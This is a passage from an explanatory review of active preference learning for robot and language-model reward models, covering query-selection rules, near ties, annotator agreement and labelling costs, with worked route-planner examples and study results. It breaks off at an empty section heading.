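After this, the robot chooses queries by information gain as usual. The correction matters because information gain only favors questions about things the prior treats as uncertain. Suppose a user neglected scenery in their demonstrations, and the route planner wrongly assigns a 95% probability to "values speed". The planner calculates that query B would yield 0.17 bits, compared with 0.71 if the prior were 50%, so it may ask about something else. If it does ask query B and the user picks the scenic road,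 the probability of "values speed" only falls to 50%, where a flat prior would have started.

The explanation names the poorly taught feature and adds, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The robot interprets the answer as if the person had followed this instruction completely:

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead of A on the named features))

All other features drop out of the formula, so the explanation turns a complicated pair into a one-feature question without changing the trajectories. As with pairs that have one main difference, the drawback is that the answer gives no information about how important the named feature is compared with the others.

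#### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distracting objects. The simulated demonstrator neglected one or two relevant features, in every possible combination, for 20 cases in all. The researchers measured the true reward of the trajectories that the robot ranked highest.

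Across the 20 cases, the corrected prior beat the standard one by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one of the stove cases. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the benefit seems to come from discarding misleading estimates of the neglected ones. The correction depends on classifying the features correctly, because when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded a good estimate and started further behind.

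Explanations had mixed effects in simulation. With two neglected features, a robot with the corrected prior did about as well with explanations as without them. With one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance peaked after a few queries and then declined. The total size of the weights has an upper limit, so as the weight of the named feature grew, the weights of the well-taught features had to shrink. The answers could not correct this because they carried no information about the balance between the named feature and the well-taught ones. With the standard prior, the robot did worse in the long run with explanations than without them.

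#### Results with people

Twelve people then used all four combinations of prior and explanation in the coffee scene. For each combination, they answered ten queries from a robot that had been badly taught about the laptop and ten from one that had been badly taught about the person nearby. The table shows each combination's average workload on the NASA Task Load Index and its average rank by preference.

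| Combination | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prior, no explanation | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected prior, no explanation | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard prior, with explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Corrected prior, with explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The corrected prior and the explanation each improved what the robot had learned after ten queries (p < 0.001 for both). They gave similar improvements when used separately, and using both gave a larger improvement than the sum of the separate ones.

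Only the explanation reduced workload (p = 0.002). It also made the choices feel easier (p = 0.002) and helped people understand what the questions were for (p = 0.026). The corrected prior had no detectable effect on workload (p = 0.985), even though it changed which pairs people saw. In this study, choosing better questions made each answer more useful to the robot, and explaining the questions also made them easier to answer.

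The conditions favoured both methods. The researchers gave the robot the true list of poorly taught features, so the study does not show how people would react to an explanation that names the wrong one. They also told participants to prefer trajectories that kept the cup upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. Once the robot named the laptop, participants only had to see which trajectory stayed further from it. This is much simpler than deciding how much a laptop's safety matters compared with a steady cup, and it may account for much of the gain in ease.

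Participants tended to rank explanations higher, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.231). With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate preference. Some participants liked being told what to attend to, but one was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance.

People who keep balancing several features could mislead the robot. Suppose the route planner asks its user to focus on scenery in query B, but the user considers everything and picks the faster, less scenic road. The planner treats speed as irrelevant to the choice, so it counts the answer as evidence that the user dislikes scenery. Merker and colleagues suggest including more features in the explanation as the robot learns, which would let people express trade-offs later. They have not tested this with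 people, and they caution that changing the instructions partway through a task might make the questions harder to understand and answer.

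## When the hardest comparisons teach the most

Most of the methods so far steer people away from near ties or help people handle them. In *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that a learner should seek out near ties. If the learner can already predict which of two options a person prefers, asking about that pair teaches it little, and the pairs still in doubt are mostly those where the options are close in reward.

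Market researchers used utility balance for a similar reason, but Zhao and Jun define exactly what the learner must achieve and prove how many answers it needs.

### Confidence intervals that include zero

Their learner uses a linear reward, as the route planner does. For every pair in a pool, it estimates how far option A leads option B in reward and calculates a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true lead. If the whole interval is above zero, A is almost certainly better, and if it is all below zero, B is. If the interval includes zero, it is still unclear which is better.

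Suppose the route planner has three pairs of roads in its pool:

| Pair | Estimated lead | Confidence interval | Half-width minus size of lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.8 to 2.8 | 0.8 |

A rule that targets the widest interval asks about pair 1, although the order of that pair is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule that picks the pair with the smallest estimated lead, asks about pair 2. The greedy rule that Zhao and Jun propose uses the last column:

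score = half the width of the interval − size of the estimated lead

The score is how much the interval must still shrink to exclude zero. The rule therefore selects pair 3, which is the furthest from being settled, though not the closest pair.

Zhao and Jun also work out how a learner that knew the true weights should divide its queries among the pairs. The ideal division minimises the largest value, across all pairs, of

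uncertainty about the pair's lead / size of the true lead

A pair with a lead of 0.1 therefore needs an estimate ten times as precise as a pair with a lead of 1. Older designs do not divide the uncertainty by the lead. G-optimal design, for example, minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair, whether or not that pair's order is clear.

A real learner doesn't know the weights, so it has to approximate this division:

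1. Ask some initial queries to get a rough estimate of the weights.
2. Work out the best division of queries for the current estimate, and ask them.
3. Remove the pairs whose estimated leads are above a threshold, halve the threshold and repeat step 2 until no pairs remain.
4. Ask all the queries from step 2 again, and estimate the final weights from the new answers only.

The last step takes a lot of resources, but the formula for the confidence interval holds only if the choice of queries did not depend on the answers used in the estimate. The greedy rule skips this step, and the guarantee of a correct order applies only to the longer procedure, not to the greedy rule.

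### What the guarantee covers

The procedure orders every pair in the pool correctly with a probability that the designer chooses, such as 95%. The number of answers it needs depends on the pool and weights, and when some pairs are close, mainly on the square of the ratio above. Zhao and Jun also prove that any method with the same guarantee needs at least a certain number of answers. This minimum is proportional to the same squared ratio, but the constant is small if the pool contains very lopsided pairs. It is 0.36 if the largest lead is 3 and 0.02 if the largest lead is 6, so the procedure is "nearly optimal" in a looser sense for such pools.

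One of their examples shows how many answers the greedy rule can save. Suppose there are 20 pairs, each testing a different feature. The lead is 0.1 in one pair and 1 in each of the other 19. A rule that targets the widest interval keeps cycling through all 20 pairs until it settles the closest one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about 20 / 0.1² = 2,000 answers. The greedy rule drops each pair once its order is clear, so it needs about 20 + 1 / 0.1² = 120.

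However, about 100 of those 120 answers are about a single pair. The person picks the better option in that pair only 52.5% of the time, and its reward is just 0.1 higher than the other's. An exact tie is even worse, because its interval will almost always include zero no matter how many times the person answers. Once every other pair is settled, the greedy rule selects only the tied pair.

### Tests with recorded labels and simulated answers

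Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on three collections of chatbot answers with existing preference labels: Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, Nectar, and a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The language model Gemma 2 turned each text into a list of numerical features, and the learner estimated a weight for each feature. It selected 50 pairs at a time. The researchers averaged the results over 50 runs and compared the rule with five others, including random selection, uncertainty sampling and D-optimal design, which reduces uncertainty about the weights as a whole.

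On the Anthropic and UltraFeedback data, the greedy rule consistently predicted new labels more accurately than all five alternatives. On Nectar it was ahead early, but uncertainty sampling later caught up. On the Anthropic data, D-optimal design improved little after a good start, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and finished strongly. The researchers note that the greedy score combines these two approaches, because it uses both the width of the interval, which resembles the D-optimal criterion, and the size of the lead, which is the basis of uncertainty sampling.

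They also used the learned reward functions to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models scored the choices, and the average scores were higher for the greedy rule than for every alternative, although some of the differences may have been due to chance.

Each pair in these tests already had one fixed label, which the learner received when it selected the pair, so nobody answered new questions. The results therefore show that the selected labels were useful for training, but not how long people would take to compare such pairs or how often they would contradict themselves.

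In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, the longer procedure settled more pairs than any alternative, both after about 10,000 answers and after 20,000. The simulation needed this many answers partly because even the easy pairs had leads of only 0.61 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better option wins 65–73% of the time in these easy pairs and 51–52% of the time in the hard ones.

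Uncertainty sampling, which looks only for the closest pairs, did much worse than every other method in this simulation, even though advocates of near ties designed the test. It concentrated on the hard pairs, which all involved similar trade-offs, so the answers gave little information about the other features.

### How much one answer reveals

The formula behind the appeal of utility balance also shows when a near tie is worthless:

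p(1 − p) × (difference in that feature)²

where p is the chance of choosing A. Statisticians call this the Fisher information. (With several features it becomes a matrix, p(1 − p) × xxᵀ, where x is the list of feature differences.) Four times as much information halves the typical error in the estimate.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the formula to argue for pairs whose features differ a lot but whose rewards differ only moderately. They compare a pair with a large difference in reward to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. It is hard to meet both criteria if making the features more different also widens the difference in reward.

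#### When only the size of the difference varies

Suppose a user values speed at 0.8 and scenery at 0.2, and the planner offers two roads, one faster by some number of points and the other more scenic by the same number. Each point of difference adds 0.6 to the faster road's lead. The last column shows the information the comparison gives about how much more the user values speed than scenery.

| Points traded | Lead of the faster road | Chance of choosing it | Information |
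| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 (query D) | 0.84 | 70% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 92% | 1.22 |
| 5 (query B) | 3 | 95% | 1.13 |
| 10 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.25 |

The information is proportional to L² × p(1 − p), where L is the lead. To find the maximum, set the derivative to zero, which gives

L × (2p − 1) = 2

The solution is L ≈ 2.4 and p ≈ 92%. The most informative pair is therefore one where the user picks the same road about 11 times in 12.

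#### When only the direction of the difference varies

Suppose the planner can choose which features differ and which road each difference favours, but the size of the difference is fixed. For query B, that size is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. The same user would be exactly undecided between two roads if one were 1.7 points faster and the other 6.9 points more scenic, a difference that also has size 7.1. Because the squared sizes are equal, the two questions differ in informativeness only through p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for the tie and 0.045 for query B, so the tie is about 5.5 times as informative.

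The tie is valuable because it shows how much scenery the user would trade for speed. If their answers split evenly, a point of speed must be worth about four points of scenery to them. The planner can use this rate to predict their choices between other roads, including choices that are far from tied. This is the strongest argument for asking about near ties, and it holds even if the order of the tied pair doesn't matter.

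Bıyık and colleagues are therefore right about one kind of near tie, and Zhao and Jun are right about another. The household robot's choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s is nearly useless because the options barely differ, but a tie can be extremely useful when each option has a large advantage over the other.

The calculation assumes that the planner knows the user's weights well enough to find the tie. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from 2026, says that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are when the reward is a neural network.

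### Easy questions first, hard questions later

At the start, before the planner has learned whether its user values speed or scenery more, the exact tie yields only 0.29 bits of information. Query B, which the two types of user confidently answer in opposite ways, yields 0.71 bits.

After a few answers, only similar hypotheses remain. Suppose no two roads in the pool differ by more than 5 points on either feature. The table shows the best query for each pair of remaining hypotheses, assuming both are equally likely.

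| Possible weights for speed | Largest lead on which they disagree | Chance that the user picks their favourite | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 3 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 0.55 or 0.45 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 |
| 0.51 or 0.49 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 |

Two similar sets of weights can rank two roads differently only if the roads are nearly tied under both. More extreme roads would make the difference clearer, but the pool doesn't contain any. A learner that keeps asking therefore runs out of questions that are both easy and informative, whichever of these selection rules it uses.

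Later answers are also less informative. Once the hypotheses are close, halving the distance between them cuts the information gain per answer to about a quarter, so the planner needs about four times as many answers to tell them apart. Whether these answers are worth collecting depends on how the learned reward will be used.

### Weights, rankings and good behaviour

Zhao and Jun want the learner to get the order of every pair right. They criticise earlier work for judging a reward function only by how good its top choice is. If a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 and answer 2 to answer 3, a reward function can correctly pick answer 1 as the best and still put the other two in the wrong order. They consider such distinctions crucial for training language models, because a reward model should measure the relative quality of all the answers. They leave open how much language models improve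 when the reward models used to train them are more accurate.

Many of these distinctions don't affect what a robot or a route planner does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that the learner should distinguish between rewards only when the difference affects behaviour. If the goal is to compare trajectories, for instance, a weight that affects only a few of them matters less than the other weights.

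Their learner needs a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two sets of weights agree for the purpose at hand. It might compare the rankings they give to a set of trajectories, or how well one predicts choices made under the other. The score for a query is the average agreement the learner expects between two sets of weights drawn from the posterior after the answer. If agreement is high, it no longer matters much which set is true. Ellis and colleagues show that the learner can calculate the score from its current sample of weights:

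score = sum over the answers of [average of P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′)] / [average of P(answer | w)]

For example, suppose the route planner has four equally likely hypotheses. The motorway is the best route under the first three, and the coast road is the best under the fourth. Let f be 1 if two hypotheses lead to the same route and 0 otherwise, and suppose the user never makes mistakes.

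| Question separates | Information gain (bits) | Expected agreement afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypotheses 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Hypotheses 1, 2 and 3 from 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

A planner that maximises information gain chooses the question in the top row, even though the answer may not determine which route to take. The answer to the question in the bottom row always does, though it gives less information about the weights.

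Ellis and colleagues compared their approach with information gain in three simulations where the learner asked about one setting and applied the reward in another. The first used artificial trajectories with 15 features. In the second, a robot arm learned where a patient wanted a spoon, and a different model of arm then used the result. The third used comments from a veterinary forum to learn what counts as good writing, and tested the result on comments from a philosophy forum. Their approach did better than information gain in all three, by up to 85%.

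The design favoured the new rules because their agreement function could use examples from the new setting, while information gain did not account for that setting. About 95% of the simulated answers matched the true reward, so the tests provide little evidence about people who struggle with close pairs.

#### Selection by regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, concentrate on finding the best behaviour. Their learner takes two plausible sets of weights and plans the best trajectory for each. It then calculates the regret for a person who has one set of weights but gets the trajectory planned for the other. They measure this mainly as a ratio of costs. In terms of reward, Ellis and colleagues write the score as

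P(w₁) × P(w₂) × (loss if w₁ is true but the machine uses w₂ + loss if w₂ is true but the machine uses w₁)

The learner finds the pair of weight sets with the highest score and asks the person to choose between their trajectories. If the roads in query B are best for the two types of user, each type loses 3 points on the other's road, so the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5. For query D, each type loses 0.84 points, so the score is 0.42.

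When the loss is large, the preferred option also leads by a large margin, so the rule tends to select easy questions without measuring difficulty. The exception is a user whose weights lie between the two sets. For example, someone who values speed and scenery equally has no preference between the options in query B.

Wilde and colleagues compared the rule with information gain in three simulations, each with ten queries per user and 200 repetitions.

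| Simulation | Correct answers with regret | Correct answers with information gain | Resulting behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car with four features | 94% | 84% | About equally good |
| Car with additional features | 96% | 92% | Better with regret |
| Mobile robot with 19 weights | 99% | 99% | Better with regret |

For the mobile robot, the regret rule found the best path in nearly all trials after five queries. In the simulation with four features, information gain estimated the weights more accurately, but the car drove no better. Error in the weights also poorly predicted how well the car would drive in new traffic situations. Its correlation with error in the new behaviour was only 0.28, compared with 0.92 for error in the original behaviour.

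Both rules produced very easy questions at first. With information gain, the typical chance of a correct answer in the four-feature simulation fell to 90% by the third question, and some answers became much less reliable. The regret rule also produced some hard questions later, when the paths being compared had become very similar. Wilde and colleagues take this as a sign that learning was nearly complete.

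Whether hard questions are still worth asking therefore depends on the goal. If the robot only needs to behave well, it can stop asking once even the largest remaining regret is small, because every path it might still choose is nearly as good as the best one. It still has to resolve these near ties if it needs a complete ranking.

The regret rule needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any set of weights, and Ellis and colleagues point out that this is often difficult. Wilde and colleagues tested the rule only on simulated users, so their experiments don't show whether real people find its questions easier.

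### When people do worse on near ties than the model predicts

The argument for asking about near ties already accounts for the mistakes that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. It also holds after counting the extra time that close decisions take, at least under the drift-diffusion model. If the feature differences are equally large, the choice in a tie still gives over three times as much information per second of deciding as the choice in a pair with a lead of 3.

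The case becomes weaker if people's errors increase faster near a tie than the formula allows. What matters is how quickly their choices change as the lead moves away from zero:

information about the lead = (change in P for a small change in the lead)² / (P × (1 − P))

For the Bradley–Terry model, this reduces to p(1 − p). Now suppose a person often gives up on close pairs and guesses. They guess with probability e^(−lead), which is 100% at a tie, 37% at a lead of 1 and 5% at a lead of 3. Otherwise, they choose as the model predicts.

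| Lead | Correct answers, standard model | Information, standard model | Correct answers with guessing | Information with guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0.25 | – | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 55% | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 0.18 | 69% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 83% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 93% | 0.07 |

For this person, a tie is the worst question instead of the best. The most informative pair of a given size has a lead of about 1.2, which they get right 69% of the time. This is still a fairly hard question, so guessing doesn't restore the case for asking only easy ones. (Less extreme guessing has a smaller effect. Someone who guesses on half of all close pairs provides a quarter of the usual information at a tie.)

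A learner whose model leaves out the guessing will also underestimate the lead. At a lead of 1, this person picks the better option 65% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a lead of 0.6. The pair then appears closer than it is, so the greedy rule keeps selecting it for longer. But the guesses favour neither option, so the learner still gets the order right with enough answers. Real people may not guess this much, since DAPPER's participants made mostly correct choices in the closest comparisons.

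Systematic errors are more dangerous than guesses. Suppose people see a photograph of each road, and the prettier photograph adds 0.3 to its road's apparent reward. If the road with the prettier photograph is really worse by 3, people still reject it 94% of the time. If it is worse by only 0.2, they choose it 52.5% of the time, and the planner tends to assign more probability to the wrong order as answers accumulate. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) describes a similar risk when language models answer in place of people. A judge's errors may cancel out over an ordinary mix of pairs, but active selection changes the mix, so they can stop canceling out.

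Attention can cause this kind of error too. Merker and colleagues note that the standard model assumes people respond only to total reward, and they let β differ for each feature in each query. In the tie between the faster road and the more scenic one, a user who looks only at speed would choose the faster road 80% of the time, and one who looks only at scenery would choose the scenic road just as often. Either user would seem to have a clear preference where none exists. This error is especially likely in the near ties that are most informative in theory, because they have large opposing differences.

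Simulations of comparative judgement, in which teachers rank essays by comparing two at a time, suggest that the best rule for choosing pairs depends on the amount of noise. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, found that choosing pairs by the entropy of the predicted result recovered rankings best at low to moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, a rule designed to spread the items' estimated qualities apart relative to the remaining uncertainty gave better rankings. With moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with random choices made little difference.

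If several people are available, the learner can also choose whom to ask. The statistical review describes methods that give each annotator their own β and select the annotator along with the query. The information in an answer is then

β² × p(1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

where p also depends on β. On an exact tie, an annotator with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. On a pair with a lead of 3, the more consistent annotator provides only about a fifth as much, because their answer is almost certain in advance. A project with both kinds of annotator should therefore give the near ties to the consistent people and the clearer pairs to everyone else.

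## Choosing which language-model answers people should compare

Chatbot developers usually train one reward model for all their users. They start with a pool of prompts (requests to the chatbot), each with two or more answers, and pay many annotators to say which answer is better. Each recorded choice is called a label, and developers request labels in batches of hundreds or thousands, not one at a time as the route planner does.

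Besides near ties, long answers and specialized subjects can make comparisons difficult. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected over 40,000 comparisons. Answers averaged about 1,700 characters, or 2,100 for programming questions, and the preceding conversation added another 2,600 on average. Annotators needed a relevant degree for scientific questions and work experience as software engineers for code. People also want different things from a chatbot, so a reader who likes short answers and one who likes thorough answers may both choose quickly but disagree.

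### What a comparison costs

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items in each of two datasets. They took 56 to 57 seconds per judgment on average, not counting idle time. The harder comparisons in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* took seven minutes.

It can be cheaper to ask for more detail about a pair than to show another one, but this depends on the detail. Talking through the reasons for a judgment afterwards took the people in *PERSONAJUDGE* about five minutes per item, five times as long as the judgment itself. Marking good and bad passages hardly lengthened the seven-minute comparisons, and it produced 10.4 training pairs on average instead of one. (The extra pairs are synthetic, one for each passage the annotator disliked, so they are not equivalent to ten separate comparisons.)

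The price of expertise varies even more than the time a comparison takes. *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s estimate of 10 to 70 cents per pair was for a small team of trained annotators. The company that recruited legal experts for *JudgmentBench* (2026) typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour. At that rate, a seven-minute comparison would cost roughly $12 to $17.

### How often people agree

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The weighted version counts strong disagreements more heavily than slight ones. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, which has 12,000. In 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred different answers and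 at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for their own dataset, but they calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. They collected three to five judgments per pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and kept the three that agreed most. They then dropped pairs where even those three were more than two points apart. If five people answer 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, the procedure keeps 2, 2 and 1, so the pair appears to show a consensus that the second answer is better, even though two of the five people preferred the first.

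Careful recruitment and training also raise agreement, so filtering does not explain the whole difference. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports low agreement at first, then a kappa of 0.71 for helpfulness ratings after the researchers removed unreliable annotators and outlying judgments. A published kappa is therefore little guide to how hard the questions were unless the researchers also report how many judgments they discarded.

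The raw percentage of agreement between annotators depends heavily on the subject. In *TaP* (2025), annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of chatbot answers. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which argument was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% when they had first found one answer much better and 59% when they had found it slightly better. Someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time would repeat 68% of their choices, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators could come from individuals choosing inconsistently.

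The rest of the disagreement comes from people who reliably want different things. Zhang and colleagues examined by hand pairs of answers that annotators disagreed on. Answer length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Each annotator may find such a pair easy to judge and still disagree with the others. Asking the same person twice can distinguish a hard question from a divisive one, but few datasets include repeats.

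### Asking only when the model is unsure

One way to buy fewer labels is to let the language model supply the answers it is confident about. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats the language model itself as a reward function:

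reward of an answer = β × (log of its probability now − log of its probability before preference training)

An answer has a high reward if training has made the model more likely to give it. (Here β is a setting that controls the training, not a person's consistency.) The selective version, ADPO, works through the dataset in batches:

1. Take a batch of prompts with two answers each.
2. Calculate the gap in reward between the two answers to each prompt.
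3. If the gap is below a threshold, ask for the human preference. If it is above the threshold, label the answer with the higher reward as the preferred one.
4. Train the model on all the labels in the batch, and move on to the next batch.

In the main experiment the threshold was 1.5, so ADPO asked whenever the Bradley–Terry model gave the likelier answer less than an 82% chance. (The formula as printed has the rule the wrong way round, with questions only about large gaps. But the number of questions rose from 16,000 to 43,000 as the researchers raised the threshold from 1.0 to 1.8, which is possible only if ADPO asks about small gaps.)

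The table shows the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None after the initial fine-tuning | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO with every label | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO stopped partway | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Selective, ignoring confident pairs | 43,000 | 58.50 |
| ADPO, using the model's own labels for confident pairs | 32,000 | 59.01 |

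ADPO used 52% of the labels and scored slightly higher than DPO with all of them. But ordinary DPO had almost reached its full score after 35,700 labels, so most of the reduction in labels didn't require selecting pairs. The version of ADPO that ignored pairs the model was confident about did no better than ordinary DPO, so ADPO's small advantage must come mainly from training on its own labels rather than from choosing better questions.

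ADPO's advantage over DPO also varied by test. It scored higher on a test of common falsehoods (45.5 versus 41.9) but lower on school mathematics (28.5 versus 29.7). With a threshold of 1.0 and only 16,000 labels, its mathematics score fell to 20.4, below the 27.9 the model scored before any preference training.

Like volume removal, ADPO does not distinguish near ties from informative pairs. Ji and colleagues also analysed a theoretical version that avoids this problem by measuring how much a pair's features differ in directions that earlier questions did not cover. It would never select two identical answers for comparison. They proved that the number of questions this version needs has a limit that does not depend on how many prompts arrive, but the proof does not extend to ADPO.

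All the preference labels came from an existing dataset, so the experiment did not test whether people could answer the selected questions. Ji and colleagues call the labels human, but the dataset appears to be a version of UltraFeedback, and Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback.

### Choosing answers that differ in quality

If a pool contains many answers to each prompt, the learner can also decide which two to compare. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models answer every prompt and used an ensemble of small networks to estimate each answer's reward and its uncertainty. They compared several rules for picking two of the 30:

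- InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.
- DTS looks for the best answers, so it often compares two strong ones.
- DRTS draws plausible rewards for the answers and picks one with a high value and one with a low value.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer could most plausibly beat the other by a wide margin.
- DeltaQwen always pairs a large model's answer with a small model's answer, and assumes that the large model's is better.

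A language model then rated the two answers. The researchers used the resulting labels to fine-tune one model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain for the reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 0.023 | 0.224 |
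| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For fine-tuning, choosing pairs with a large gap in quality worked far better than choosing uncertain ones. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. Over half of DRTS's total gain came from one benchmark on which an automatic judge compares the model's answers. On the other three benchmarks, though, its average gain was still more than twice that of random pairs.

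Reward models benefited less. They needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset, and InfoMax did about as well as random selection (the researchers treat differences below 0.02 on this benchmark as noise).

DeltaQwen had the largest gain from fine-tuning although nobody labelled its pairs. A pair can therefore be useful for training even when everyone can predict that the large model's answer is better. The label adds almost no information, but the text still gives the language model a good answer to imitate and a bad one to avoid. There is no reason to pay a person to compare the answers in such a pair.

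Melikidze and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of labels, and they list an interface for human annotators among their future plans. They did not measure how much time or effort people would need to compare their pairs. Wide gaps in quality between the answers should make the comparisons easier, but not necessarily quick.

### Do difficult pairs harm training?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too difficult for a language model to learn from and make it worse. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO, and calculated for each pair in the other half:

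difficulty = −ln(predicted probability of the recorded choice)

They averaged the result over three such splits. The difficulty is 0.69 if the model gives each answer a 50% chance, and 3.0 if it gives the recorded choice only a 5% chance. The most difficult pairs by this measure are therefore those where the model confidently predicts the opposite of the recorded choice, not those where it gives each answer about a 50% chance.

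How difficult a pair was to learn depended largely on the pair itself. Across 40 training runs with different models and data, the models learned to predict the same 300 test pairs in a similar order. Four models trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback did better than models trained on all of it, and the difficult pairs lowered the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4%. Changing the training order of the easy pairs made little difference, so the improvement came from leaving out the difficult ones.

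To test whether the difficult pairs have the wrong labels, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% in a smaller dataset. This did not help, which shows only that most of those labels were not wrong. If 40% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave 60% wrong. Reversing the labels would also make no difference if people were evenly divided over these pairs.

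Models of different sizes provide better evidence that some of the pairs contain something to learn. A model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. Pairs that are too difficult today may be useful for next year's model, which is a good reason to set them aside instead of deleting them.

This method cannot directly save annotators any work, because the difficulty of a pair depends on its label. Developers learn that a pair is difficult only after annotators have labeled it.

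Other results favour uncertain pairs. Zhao and Jun proposed a rule for choosing pairs whose order is still in doubt, and reward models trained on those pairs predicted recorded preferences better than ones trained on random pairs. The conflict with Gao and colleagues' results may arise because they fine-tuned language models, while Zhao and Jun wanted an accurate reward model. A reward model has to rank two good answers correctly, which is hard to learn from pairs where one answer is obviously bad. Fine-tuning only has to move the language model from worse answers towards better ones. The results for InfoMax fit this explanation, since it was much worse than random selection for fine-tuning but not for training the reward model.

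### Hard for the model or hard for people

A small reward gap, a high training loss and disagreement within an ensemble all measure how hard a comparison is for a model to predict, not how hard it is for a person to make. People may find a comparison easy even if the model predicts it wrongly, or struggle with one it predicts well.

| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for the model | A relevant answer and an irrelevant one | A long calculation in which one answer contains a small slip |
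| Hard for the model | A joke that works only in the local dialect | Two cautious legal opinions that reach different conclusions |

People's time is best spent on pairs like the joke, which they can judge quickly but the model can't. Pairs like the legal opinions need specialists, probably more than one per pair.

A model's confidence can be a poor guide to how people will answer. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, human annotators agreed on 58% of pairs of arguments whether the gap between the two was small or large, and on 52% when it was medium. The gap was apparently the difference between the scores an AI judge had given the arguments.

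Reward models can also be confident about pairs people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the combined judgments in HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. The average difference was 1.22 where annotators had opposing preferences, and 1.34 where those preferences were strong on both sides. A selective learner like ADPO would probably label many of these pairs itself instead of asking people.

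### Dividing the work between people and AI

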